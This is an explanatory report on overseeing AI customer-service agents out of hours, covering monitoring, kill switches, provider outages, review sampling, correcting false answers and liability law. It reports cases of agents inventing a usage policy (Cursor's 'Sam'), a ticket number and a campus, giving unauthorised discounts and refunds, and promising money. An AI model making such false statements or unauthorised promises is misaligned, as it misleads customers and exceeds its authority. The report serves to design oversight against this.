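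Complaints are an unreliable way to detect mistakes because customers rarely object to those in their favour, such as the out-of-policy refunds that IBM found. Totals also miss some problems. The British shop's AI assistant that offered 80% off had spent an hour talking to one customer, and an alert for unusually long conversations might have caught the problem before the customer placed the order. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* traces the case to a Reddit post of 6 February 2026.

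The monitoring software can fail too, so it should send the agent's tools a signal every few minutes. If the signal stops, the tools should stop making payments or account changes.

### Who may restart the agent

It should be easier to stop the agent than to restart it. Monitoring software or any on-call employee can suspend a tool or switch off the agent, preferably by withdrawing its access credentials. Only a named employee who knows what went wrong should turn either back on. If that employee is asleep, a suspended tool, such as the one for issuing refunds, can stay off until morning.

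The toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap took its agent offline in 2026 after the agent gave out false information, then found and fixed the root cause, according to CX Foundation (2026). In July the company was still considering what role AI should play in its customer support.

Before restarting the agent, the employee should test the fix on stored conversations, including ordinary ones that the agent handled well. The company in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* replays conversations this way to check which ones a change fixes and which it breaks. In one exercise with 200 conversations, the first change to the agent's instructions raised the share the agent handled correctly from 79% to 83%. Two more changes together added only half a percentage point. People approved each change, and the system never rewrote its own rules from its logs.

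### The policy that Cursor's agent invented

In April 2025, Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, learned from its users that its AI support agent had invented a policy. Some users had been logged out when they switched between computers. When one of them asked support why, the agent, called "Sam", replied with an email that described Cursor as "designed to work with one device per subscription", according to eWeek.

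Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* on 19 April that a user had posted about the logouts on Reddit and the programmers' forum Hacker News earlier that week. Other users then said they were cancelling their subscriptions. According to dev.ua, the company replied on Reddit three hours later, denying that the policy existed.

Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes a report by The Register, names Anysphere's co-founder Michael Truell as the writer of that reply. He wrote that the company had changed login sessions to improve security and was investigating whether this had caused the logouts. On Hacker News, he added that the company had refunded the user who raised the issue and now labelled AI replies to support emails. The logouts seem to have come from a timing fault on slow connections, which Anysphere fixed.

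None of these accounts places the episode outside working hours. If it had happened at night, the correction could have taken much longer than three hours, and more customers might have received the false answer.

The invented policy also hid a real bug. Companies often learn about bugs from support emails, but this agent presented the bug as a rule. Monitoring software could have detected a sudden increase in questions about logouts, or an answer that cited a policy missing from the knowledge base. Another Cursor customer told Goldman that support had sent the same canned reply, probably written by AI, several times about an error that never cleared. A simple count of identical replies to each customer would catch that.

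In April 2026, Facebook's AI support agent gave a customer an invented ticket number, according to CX Foundation. At night, this could leave a customer waiting for an employee who has no record of the case. Ordinary code can prevent this error by checking every ticket number against the ticket system before the message goes out.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

An agent also stops working if the company that runs its language model has an outage. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time. The table combines the providers' status notices with press reports and gives times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

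| Service | Problems began | Problems ended | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | Infrastructure problems |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three had problems at once for 93 minutes, which matches the times in the table. The overlap would be 78 minutes if ChatGPT's problems began at 14:58, the start time in *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) from Pulsetic, a monitoring service that keeps copies of providers' status notices. OpenAI's own entry confirms the problem and its resolution but gives no times. IsDown, another monitoring service, lists a first notice at 14:43 in its *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), which supports the earlier start behind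 the 93-minute figure.

Customer service agents usually reach a model through an API, the connection that other companies' software uses. Ticong reports that the outages affected Claude's API, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that they affected Grok's. It is less clear whether they affected OpenAI's API. OpenAI's notice named ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, while an AI-written summary on IsDown also lists APIs. "Elevated errors" can mean that only some requests fail, so some agents built on these models may have kept working.

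The outages have no known common cause. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to unnamed "compute partners" affected by the failure in Memphis (Engadget, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026), but no provider linked its outage to another's.

It was morning in the United States, so many American companies had employees available, but in Sydney the problems lasted from about 11:23 p.m. to 3:07 a.m. Other outages have happened late in the American evening. Claude had elevated errors from 9:50 p.m. to 12:36 a.m. Pacific time on 23–24 August, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). OpenAI had problems from about 9:46 p.m. to 12:01 a.m. on 2 June, when replies to some API requests took longer than usual to begin (OpenAI, 2026).

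Software should therefore check for slow replies as well as errors, and it shouldn't rely on the provider's status page. Pulsetic's record of the August incident starts 16 minutes after the errors did. Sending the agent a test question every minute would reveal the problem sooner.

### Switching to another model

A company can prepare a backup model for such outages, but the backup probably needs to come from another provider. On 3 September, Anthropic's list of affected models included older versions of Claude, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), so switching to one of those would not have helped at first. Even a second provider might have failed during the 93-minute overlap.

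Ticong recommends testing a fallback by temporarily removing the main model and checking that employees can finish the same task without new access or help from engineers. For unstaffed hours, the test should also check that the switch to the backup model works without any employee. The backup model needs its own error tests. Until it passes them, it should answer questions and prepare actions but not issue refunds.

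The agent can return to the main model automatically, since an outage doesn't mean the agent was at fault. But it shouldn't switch back as soon as one reply succeeds. On 23 July, a failure at an infrastructure supplier caused an outage at OpenAI (OpenAI, 2026). Services began to recover at 11:16 a.m. Pacific time, but were disrupted again and did not fully recover until 2:26 p.m. Waiting for half an hour of successful tests would reduce unnecessary switching, though it might not have prevented a second switch that day.

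### What customers need when nobody can answer

If the agent and its backup both fail at night, customers need a fallback that doesn't use a language model. Before an outage, a deployer should know who is responsible for an unresolved query while the bot is down and how the customer can reach the company. Both questions come from a promotional article by a telecoms seller on ITWeb (2026).

The fallback can be a web page or a recorded phone message, hosted separately from the agent. It should start with emergency numbers, because the model that normally detects emergencies may not be working. Fixed rules, such as the one that reacts to "smell gas", should keep running in ordinary code. Customers need buttons for urgent actions that don't require a conversation, such as freezing a card. For everything else, a form or voicemail can create a ticket with a named owner and a realistic reply time.

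Conversations interrupted by an outage need separate treatment. A customer who was waiting for a refund confirmation may not know whether the payment went through, and the agent may not have that information when it restarts. The software should check the payment record before anyone retries the refund.

At 400 conversations a night, about 52 would begin during a 93-minute outage. If they all became tickets at 12 minutes each, they would add more than ten hours of work to the morning. Most of these customers never needed a person, so when the model recovers, the agent can answer the stored messages and escalate only the cases it normally would. It should first check whether each question is still current, because a customer who asked about a delivery due that night may already have the parcel.

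### What to review first in the morning

The morning team should start with the promises the agent made overnight, because some have deadlines within the hour. The ticket list may not include them all, since an agent can promise a callback without creating a ticket. Software can search the night's messages for promised times, payments and calls, and list those with no matching record.

The team should next review actions that the company will soon be unable to undo. If the agent cancelled the wrong order at 3 a.m., an employee may be able to restore it until the stock sells out. A wrong delivery address is most urgent if the lorry leaves at 9 a.m. The team should sort these cases by the time left to reverse them, so a £30 parcel leaving in ten minutes may come before a £100 refund that the bank has already processed.

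The team should take a random sample of the remaining conversations only after that. Reviewers need to read each conversation in full, because one bad reply can make a conversation fail even when the other replies are good. In the final round of the replay exercise in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, the agent handled 92.6% of individual turns correctly but only 83.5% of whole conversations.

### Random samples and targeted checks

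On the example night, the 380 conversations that the detector didn't flag include 2 that needed a person. If an employee reads a random 60, the chance of including at least one of them is

1 − (320/380 × 319/379) ≈ 29%.

To raise it to 90%, the employee would have to read about 260 conversations. At two minutes each, that would take more than eight and a half hours instead of two.

A clean sample doesn't prove that the night went well. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 60 conversations, the fault rate could still be about 5%.

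Random samples are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If the agent had given the same false answer in 20 of the 380 conversations, there would be a 97% chance that at least one was in the sample. Clean samples from several nights can also be combined, provided that the agent and its instructions haven't changed. Five such nights, or 300 conversations without a fault, would be decent evidence that fewer than 1% are faulty.

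To find rare problems on a particular night, reviewers need to read the conversations most likely to contain them. Useful signs include a customer who repeats a question, leaves right after a refusal or returns in the morning, and an agent that calls the same tool several times. Suppose 40 of the 380 conversations show such signs and each missed case has a 70% chance of being among them. An employee who reads those 40 and a random 20 of the other 340 has about a 92% chance of finding at least one missed case. Reading 60 random conversations takes the same amount of work but gave a 29% chance.

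The 70% is an assumption, and if it were only 20%, the chance would fall to 43%. The random part is still necessary because it can reveal faults nobody thought to look for, and because the targeted conversations alone would exaggerate the fault rate.

Missed escalations are only one kind of fault. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* reports that 89.5% of the agent's conversations reviewed after launch met the reviewers' standard, compared with 79% for the company's older system. At the agent's rate, about 42 of a night's 400 conversations would fail to meet it, although many of the problems might be minor.

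### How well people and models find errors

These calculations assume that reviewers notice every fault in the conversations they read. If they catch only half, a clean sample of 60 conversations provides about as much evidence as a perfect review of 30, and the fault rate could be nearly 10%.

A model can read all 380 conversations, but how much work it leaves for employees depends heavily on its accuracy. In Mazza and Levi's escalation test, GPT-5.5 was right 89% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 56%. If those rates applied equally to good and bad conversations, GPT-5.5 would wrongly flag about 42 sound conversations and have an 89% chance of catching each missed case. An employee could check the conversations it flagged in about an hour and a half. GPT-5.4-nano would wrongly flag about 166 sound conversations and fail to catch nearly half of the missed cases.

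The test involved one fairly clear rule, so a model might do worse at finding an invented policy or a subtle misunderstanding. The missed cases have also already escaped one detector, and a similar model may overlook them for the same reason. It helps to give the reviewer, human or model, the evidence behind each answer. The system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* logs the search results, the rules that applied and the stated reason for each decision. A reviewer might accept the email from Cursor's "Sam" if they saw it alone, but not if they could see that the knowledge base had no such policy.

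Human judgement is also an imperfect standard, as the annotators' disagreements about frustrated customers showed. Reviewers, like recruiters who use AI scores, should record their own judgement before seeing the model's.

The evidence on workload is mixed and indirect. Avery and colleagues found that recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, while the large study of telephone nurses found no evidence of decision fatigue. Neither the recruiters nor the nurses were checking an agent's transcripts, and reading 60 mostly faultless ones may be more tedious than either job.

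A company can measure the effect by planting errors, as in the test for recruiters, with some near the start of the morning sample and some near the end. It will need to collect results over time, because finding 8 of 10 planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%. Finding 80 of 100 narrows the range to about 71% to 87%. If reviewers miss more errors late in the sample or on busy mornings, the company should give them fewer transcripts or more time.

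### Correcting an answer that many customers received

Suppose someone edits the shop's returns policy at closing time and accidentally gives customers 3 days to report damage instead of 30. By morning, the agent has given 40 customers the wrong deadline. An employee first has to correct the knowledge base and test the agent with several versions of the question, because the wrong deadline may also appear in saved summaries or on another help page.

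The next job is to find everyone who received the answer. Searching for "3 days" would miss replies such as "you had until Tuesday", so the search should cover the meaning as well as the words. If it finds 90% of the 40 customers, four will still believe the false deadline. It may be safer to write to everyone who asked about damaged goods after the edit, since an unnecessary correction does little harm.

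The company should first contact customers who may already have acted on the answer. Someone who was about to throw away a broken coffee machine needs a phone call more than someone who was asking before buying one. The message should state what the agent got wrong, give the correct deadline and explain how to reopen a claim. For example, it could say, "Last night our AI assistant told you that you had 3 days to report damage. You have 30. If we refused your claim, reply to this message and we will look at it again."

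The correction should go through the channel the customer used. A public notice can reach people the search missed, but it can't replace individual messages. Truell's post on Reddit corrected the false policy for people who read the forum, but a Cursor user who had only received Sam's email might never have seen it.

The company should add the correction to each customer's record so that the agent doesn't repeat the old answer when the customer returns. It should keep the original transcript unchanged, partly because it may later serve as evidence. An employee should then reopen any claims the agent refused because of the false deadline, including those of customers who never reply.

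## Deciding who answers for the agent's mistakes

Correcting false answers and reopening claims can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, but someone still has to bear the cost. Suppose that at 3 a.m. the shop's agent tells the customer with the broken £180 coffee machine to buy a replacement anywhere and promises the shop will reimburse up to £250. The shop has no such policy. By 3:20 a.m. the customer has ordered a £240 machine from a competitor.

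The customer needs to know who will pay. The shop may want its vendor to contribute, and someone inside the shop has to answer for the gap that allowed the promise. These responsibilities are separate, so the shop may owe the customer money even if the vendor's software caused the error and no employee did anything wrong.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline didn't accept applications after the trip. Moffatt bought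 two last-minute flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused to pay. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website, and said the airline was responsible for everything on it.

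Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue or misleading, it must have made the statement negligently, the customer must have reasonably relied on it, and the reliance must have caused a loss. He found that all five were met. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another.

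He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, both at Moffatt's expense. Its own fares and taxes give damages of $670.88.)

The damages were meant to put Moffatt in the position he would have been in without the false statement. By the same measure, the coffee machine customer would have received a £180 refund and perhaps bought a similar machine for £180, so the loss is about £60. Honouring the promise would also cost the shop £60 on top of the refund it already owed. Fighting over that amount would be foolish unless the agent had made the same promise to hundreds of people.

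*Moffatt* is more famous than its legal weight justifies, since it is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* predicts that the lasting rules on AI and corporate liability will come from elsewhere. Air Canada also defended itself badly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked, didn't explain why it should not be liable, and relied on contract terms it never showed the tribunal. A company that could prove careful testing and monitoring might persuade another tribunal that it had taken reasonable care.

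### Later rulings in Germany and China

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled against Aesthetify, a company that sells cosmetic treatments and whose chatbot had misdescribed its doctors' qualifications. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, according to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*. The law firm MME (2026) adds that the company would be responsible even if it had trained the chatbot only on accurate data.

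The court did not have to decide whether a misled patient could claim damages, because a consumer association had brought the case under unfair competition law to stop the false statements. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final in June because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the Canadian and German cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. That seems right for false information but is less certain for promises, as a Chinese case shows.

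In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*. The court dismissed his claim in January 2026. Sixth Tone reports that the court reasoned that an AI cannot make a legally binding declaration by itself and that the developer had not authorised this one to make any on its behalf. Neither side appealed. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the Chinese approach as based on fault, with courts strict about illegal content but pragmatic about accuracy.

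A shop could not easily use this defence. Liang was using a general chatbot that was not meant to offer compensation, while the shop put its agent on its own website to handle refunds. A customer therefore has good reason to think the agent can speak for the shop about money.

### Contracts that no employee has seen

In the United States, a company can't escape a contract merely because no employee was working when its agent made it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, applies in every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, reproduced in the West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, a person can form a contract by dealing with a company's electronic agent. Two electronic agents can also form a contract with each other, even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions.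 The rule on contracts between agents becomes more important as customers use their own AI assistants to negotiate. The company's intention to contract comes from its decision to program and use the agent.

Section 14 only removes the objection that no human was involved. Ordinary contract law still determines whether a message was a definite offer and what its terms were, so not everything an agent writes becomes a contract. The act's drafters had simpler software in mind, such as a program that orders stock when supplies run low, so courts may still have to work out how it applies to an agent that can improvise.

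Section 10 of the act deals with customers' own errors. Suppose a customer orders 11 coffee machines at 2 a.m. instead of 1, and the agent gives them no chance to check or correct the order. The customer can then cancel its effect, but only if they

- promptly tell the company about the error and that they didn't intend the order;
- follow the company's reasonable instructions for returning anything they received; and
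- have not used the goods or benefited from them.

The company can't remove this right in its terms and conditions. It can avoid most such disputes by having the agent show the quantity and price and wait for confirmation, because the right exists only if the customer had no chance to correct the error. The company should also accept reports of mistakes at night and record when they arrive, because whether a report was prompt depends partly on how easily the customer could reach the company.

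The rule doesn't cover errors by the agent. If the agent offers the wrong price, the company has to rely on the general law of mistake, which helps it most when the customer knew or should have known that something was wrong. A US customer who had spent an hour coaxing an agent into an 80% discount would be in a weak position, much weaker than that of a customer who believed an agent's plausible 90-day deadline.

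### What regulators expect

Few people will sue over £60, but a regulator can act when a company misleads many customers. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does, just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the consumer law behind it is.

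For refunds, the authority wants someone with appropriate experience to review the agent's exchanges regularly and check that its decisions fit each request. It also expects companies to fix problems quickly, especially when an agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. It makes no exception for unstaffed hours and does not define "quickly". A company whose software blocked a false promise at 3:30 a.m. would probably find it easier to show that it acted quickly than one that found the promise at 9 a.m., after 40 customers had read it.

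### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, whether or not they were careless. It explicitly counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. However, most of the mistakes AI agents make in customer service and recruitment fall outside it.

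In the text adopted by the Council of the EU, Article 6 limits compensation to three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and the loss or corruption of data. Property doesn't count if its owner uses it only for professional purposes, and data doesn't count if its owner uses it for professional purposes at all, even alongside private ones. A recital adds that purely economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under the directive. Applied to an agent's overnight mistakes, the rules look like this:

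| The agent's mistake | Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refuses a £180 refund | Money only | No |
| Rejects a suitable job candidate | A lost opportunity, perhaps discrimination | No |
| Reveals a customer's address | A privacy infringement | Not by itself |
| Deletes a customer's family photos | Lost private data | Yes, if the agent was defective and nobody can restore the photos for free |
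| Tells a customer that a faulty machine is safe to use, and it burns the kitchen | Damaged property | Possibly |
| Tells someone with chest pain to wait until morning, and their condition worsens | Personal injury | Possibly |

The last two are uncertain because the customer must show that the product was defective, as well as showing an injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts will have to decide when one bad answer is enough to show this. The claim is probably easier to make if the vendor sold the agent as a way to detect emergencies, because courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. A general warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't make a defective product safe.

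Where the directive does apply, the injured person may have several companies to claim from. The vendor is the obvious manufacturer, but a deployer can count as one if it presents the agent as its own product under its own name. The supplier of a defective component can also be liable, and that supplier might be the company that made the language model. If more than one company is liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and no contract between the companies can reduce that claim.

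An agent in service before the date stays under the older directive, at least until someone substantially modifies it. Customers or candidates whose losses the directive doesn't cover can still use other law, such as contract, consumer protection, data protection or discrimination rules.

### Dividing the cost between deployer and vendor

A deployer that has compensated its customers may want the money back from its vendor. Sometimes the person harmed sues the vendor directly, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, but usually the contract between the two companies determines who bears the cost.

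Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees for the past twelve months, and exclude indirect losses. Suppose a large shop pays its vendor £2,000 a month under such a contract. On a Friday evening the vendor installs a faulty update, and by Monday the agent has promised 600 customers that the shop will pay for a replacement bought elsewhere. At £60 each, the promises cost the shop £36,000. It can recover at most £24,000 from the vendor, so it bears at least £12,000 itself. If the fault happens three months into the contract, the cap may be as low as £6,000, and the shop would then bear at least £30,000.

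The vendor might also argue that money paid to honour promises is an indirect loss, in which case the shop could recover nothing. If the shop's own knowledge base contained the mistake, the vendor probably owes nothing. The nightly cap on refunds wouldn't have helped, because the agent only made promises over the weekend and paid no money. This is a good reason to check outgoing messages for promises as well as limiting payments.

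Before signing, a deployer should therefore compare the cap with the most expensive fault that could continue through a long weekend. A small customer may not be able to negotiate a higher cap, but it can ask for a ban on updates shortly before unstaffed hours, a duty to report faults at any hour, and access to the logs. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator IMDA, similarly suggests that contracts set out each side's obligations on security, performance and data protection, and that deployers ask vendors for records of the agent's tool calls. If the contract leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether it can accept the risk. It can also give the agent less access, which limits losses that no contract would repay. The pharmaceutical company MSD, for example, by default prevents the AI features in its vendors' products from acting outside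 those products.

Under the EU directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into a larger product may agree not to try to recover compensation from that company. A deployer that counts as a manufacturer could sign such a clause and then have to pay for an injury alone.

Insurance can cover some of what the vendor won't, depending on the wording. A cyber policy may cover mainly attacks and data breaches, while a professional liability policy may cover bad advice but exclude AI. Suppose the shop in the example has a policy that covers the agent's errors, but the shop must pay the first £1,000 of each claim. If the insurer treats the weekend as one event, it pays £11,000 of the shop's £12,000. If it treats each of the 600 promises as a separate £60 claim, it pays nothing. Agents tend to fail overnight through one fault that affects many customers, so anyone buying cover for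 an AI agent should ask how the policy handles such a fault.

### Who is responsible inside the company

The shop can't learn from a lawsuit or an insurance payment which employee should have prevented the promise. The Singaporean framework, which is not law, gives the most detailed official advice on assigning that responsibility. Singapore launched it in January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

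IMDA suggests dividing responsibility among four groups. Senior decision makers choose what the company may use agents for, product teams build, test and monitor them, cybersecurity teams protect them, and the employees who use them follow the rules and report problems. In one of its examples, the consultancy PwC Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. A named owner is accountable for the system's use, one team advises on risks, another builds and monitors the system, and subject specialists check every draft before anyone relies on it.

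PwC's drafts can wait for a specialist to review them, but a customer service agent's replies at night reach customers before any employee has read them. The shop therefore also needs an on-call role. The table divides the duties among four people and shows when each would be at fault for the 3 a.m. promise.

| Role | Duty | At fault if |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the authority limits | Decide what the agent may do and promise, and test every change | Nothing stopped the agent from promising money outside the shop's policy |
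| On-call employee | Answer alerts within the agreed time, and stop a tool or the agent if necessary | An alert about the promise arrived and the employee ignored it |
| Reviewer | Check the night's work each morning and report faults to the owner | The same promise had appeared in an earlier review, and the reviewer did not report it |
| Executive | Decide whether the agent may run unstaffed, and provide the money and staff to do it safely | The owner had asked for a check on promises and the executive refused to pay for it |

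Suppose the shop's alarms cover refunds but not promises, so no alert goes out. The on-call employee sleeps through the night and has done nothing wrong. At 8:20 a.m. the reviewer's search for unrecorded promises finds the message. The reviewer tells the customer that the shop will honour the promise and reports the problem to the owner, who adds a check on outgoing messages. The mistake is the owner's if they had never thought about promises, but the executive should answer for it if they had turned down the check in October to save money.

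The test also shows a gap in the table. If the vendor's update caused the promise, somebody at the shop should have decided whether to accept an update on a Friday evening. That duty fits best with the owner of the authority limits, who could allow changes only on days when employees will be there to check the results. In a small shop, one person can hold several of these roles, but someone else should also review the limits that person sets.

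### The on-call employee and the moral crumple zone

After a failure, people often blame the person closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how this can happen to someone who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people who designed and managed it.

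One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which also began on a night shift. At 4 a.m., two workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as planned, but a relief valve stuck open and water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and its other readings were misleading. The operators thought there was too much water, so they switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

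Newspapers blamed human error. Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the blocked pipe, and the designers had built a control room that hid what the operators most needed to know. Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

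A handful of famous accidents can't show how often this happens, and none of them involved a customer service agent. But an on-call employee could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the agent makes a false promise to a customer, and at 3:10 a.m. an alert wakes the employee with the words "unusual response detected". The employee's phone doesn't show the conversation, and only a manager may switch off the agent. The employee presses "acknowledge", the only button available, and goes back to sleep. By morning the agent has repeated the promise to 30 customers. The only person named in the log is the employee, who is recorded as having seen the alert and done nothing about it.

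A recruiter who has 90 seconds to review each overnight interview can be in a similar position, formally responsible for decisions they had no real chance to check.

The company, not an individual employee, should usually be responsible for compensation, because customers shouldn't have to find out which employee made a mistake. Inside the company, a named person is still necessary, because a fault can go unrepaired when everyone is responsible for it, just as a ticket addressed to "Support" can go unanswered. IMDA also warns that responsibility becomes diffuse when many people and companies take part in running an agent. The company should hold the named person responsible only for what they could have known and changed.

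### Powers, time and records

The on-call employee needs the power to block a statement, suspend a tool or switch off the agent without asking anyone. Managers should not punish the employee for a reasonable intervention that turns out to be unnecessary, or the employee will hesitate the next time. The owner of the authority limits needs the power to delay a launch or an update, even when the sales team wants it released that evening. The reviewer needs the power to overrule the agent and compensate customers up to a set sum.

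Each of them also needs enough time. On-call duty should be paid and shared, with few enough alerts that the employee can take each one seriously. IMDA recommends tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they overrule an agent, since very fast approvals or very few changes may mean that they are approving without checking. Planting errors is a better test, but managers can use these figures to decide where to look. If a reviewer approves everything in seconds because there are 200 cases waiting, the manager should reduce the workload before questioning the reviewer's diligence.

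The system should also stay safe when nobody responds. IMDA recommends refusing by default any action that needs approval when the agent's human supervisors are unreachable. Then, if the on-call employee doesn't wake up, the result is a delay rather than a payment to a thief. Protective steps, such as freezing a stolen card, are exempt from this default.

Finally, the people responsible need records, both to make decisions during the night and to explain them later. For the 3 a.m. promise, the shop should keep

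- the full conversation, with times;
- the instructions, the knowledge base entries and the version of the model that the agent was using at that moment;
- every tool the agent called, and the result;
- every alert, including what the employee could see and which actions were available to them; and
- each later change, with the name of the person who approved it.

The conversation alone doesn't show whether the agent invented the promise or copied it from a bad knowledge base entry, and that may decide whether the vendor pays. IMDA cautions that a model's explanation of its reasoning may not faithfully reflect why the agent acted as it did, so the agent's search results and tool calls deserve more weight.

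A company with poor records can also lose a case against a customer. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada had the best information about what the reduced fare would have been but did not provide it, so Rivers inferred that it had no evidence against Moffatt's figure. In most US states, a company that prevents customers from saving or printing an electronic record cannot enforce that record against them. A chat window that disappears when the conversation ends could therefore hurt the company's case. The shop should let customers download the conversation and keep its own copy for as long as a claim is likely, within the limits of data protection law.
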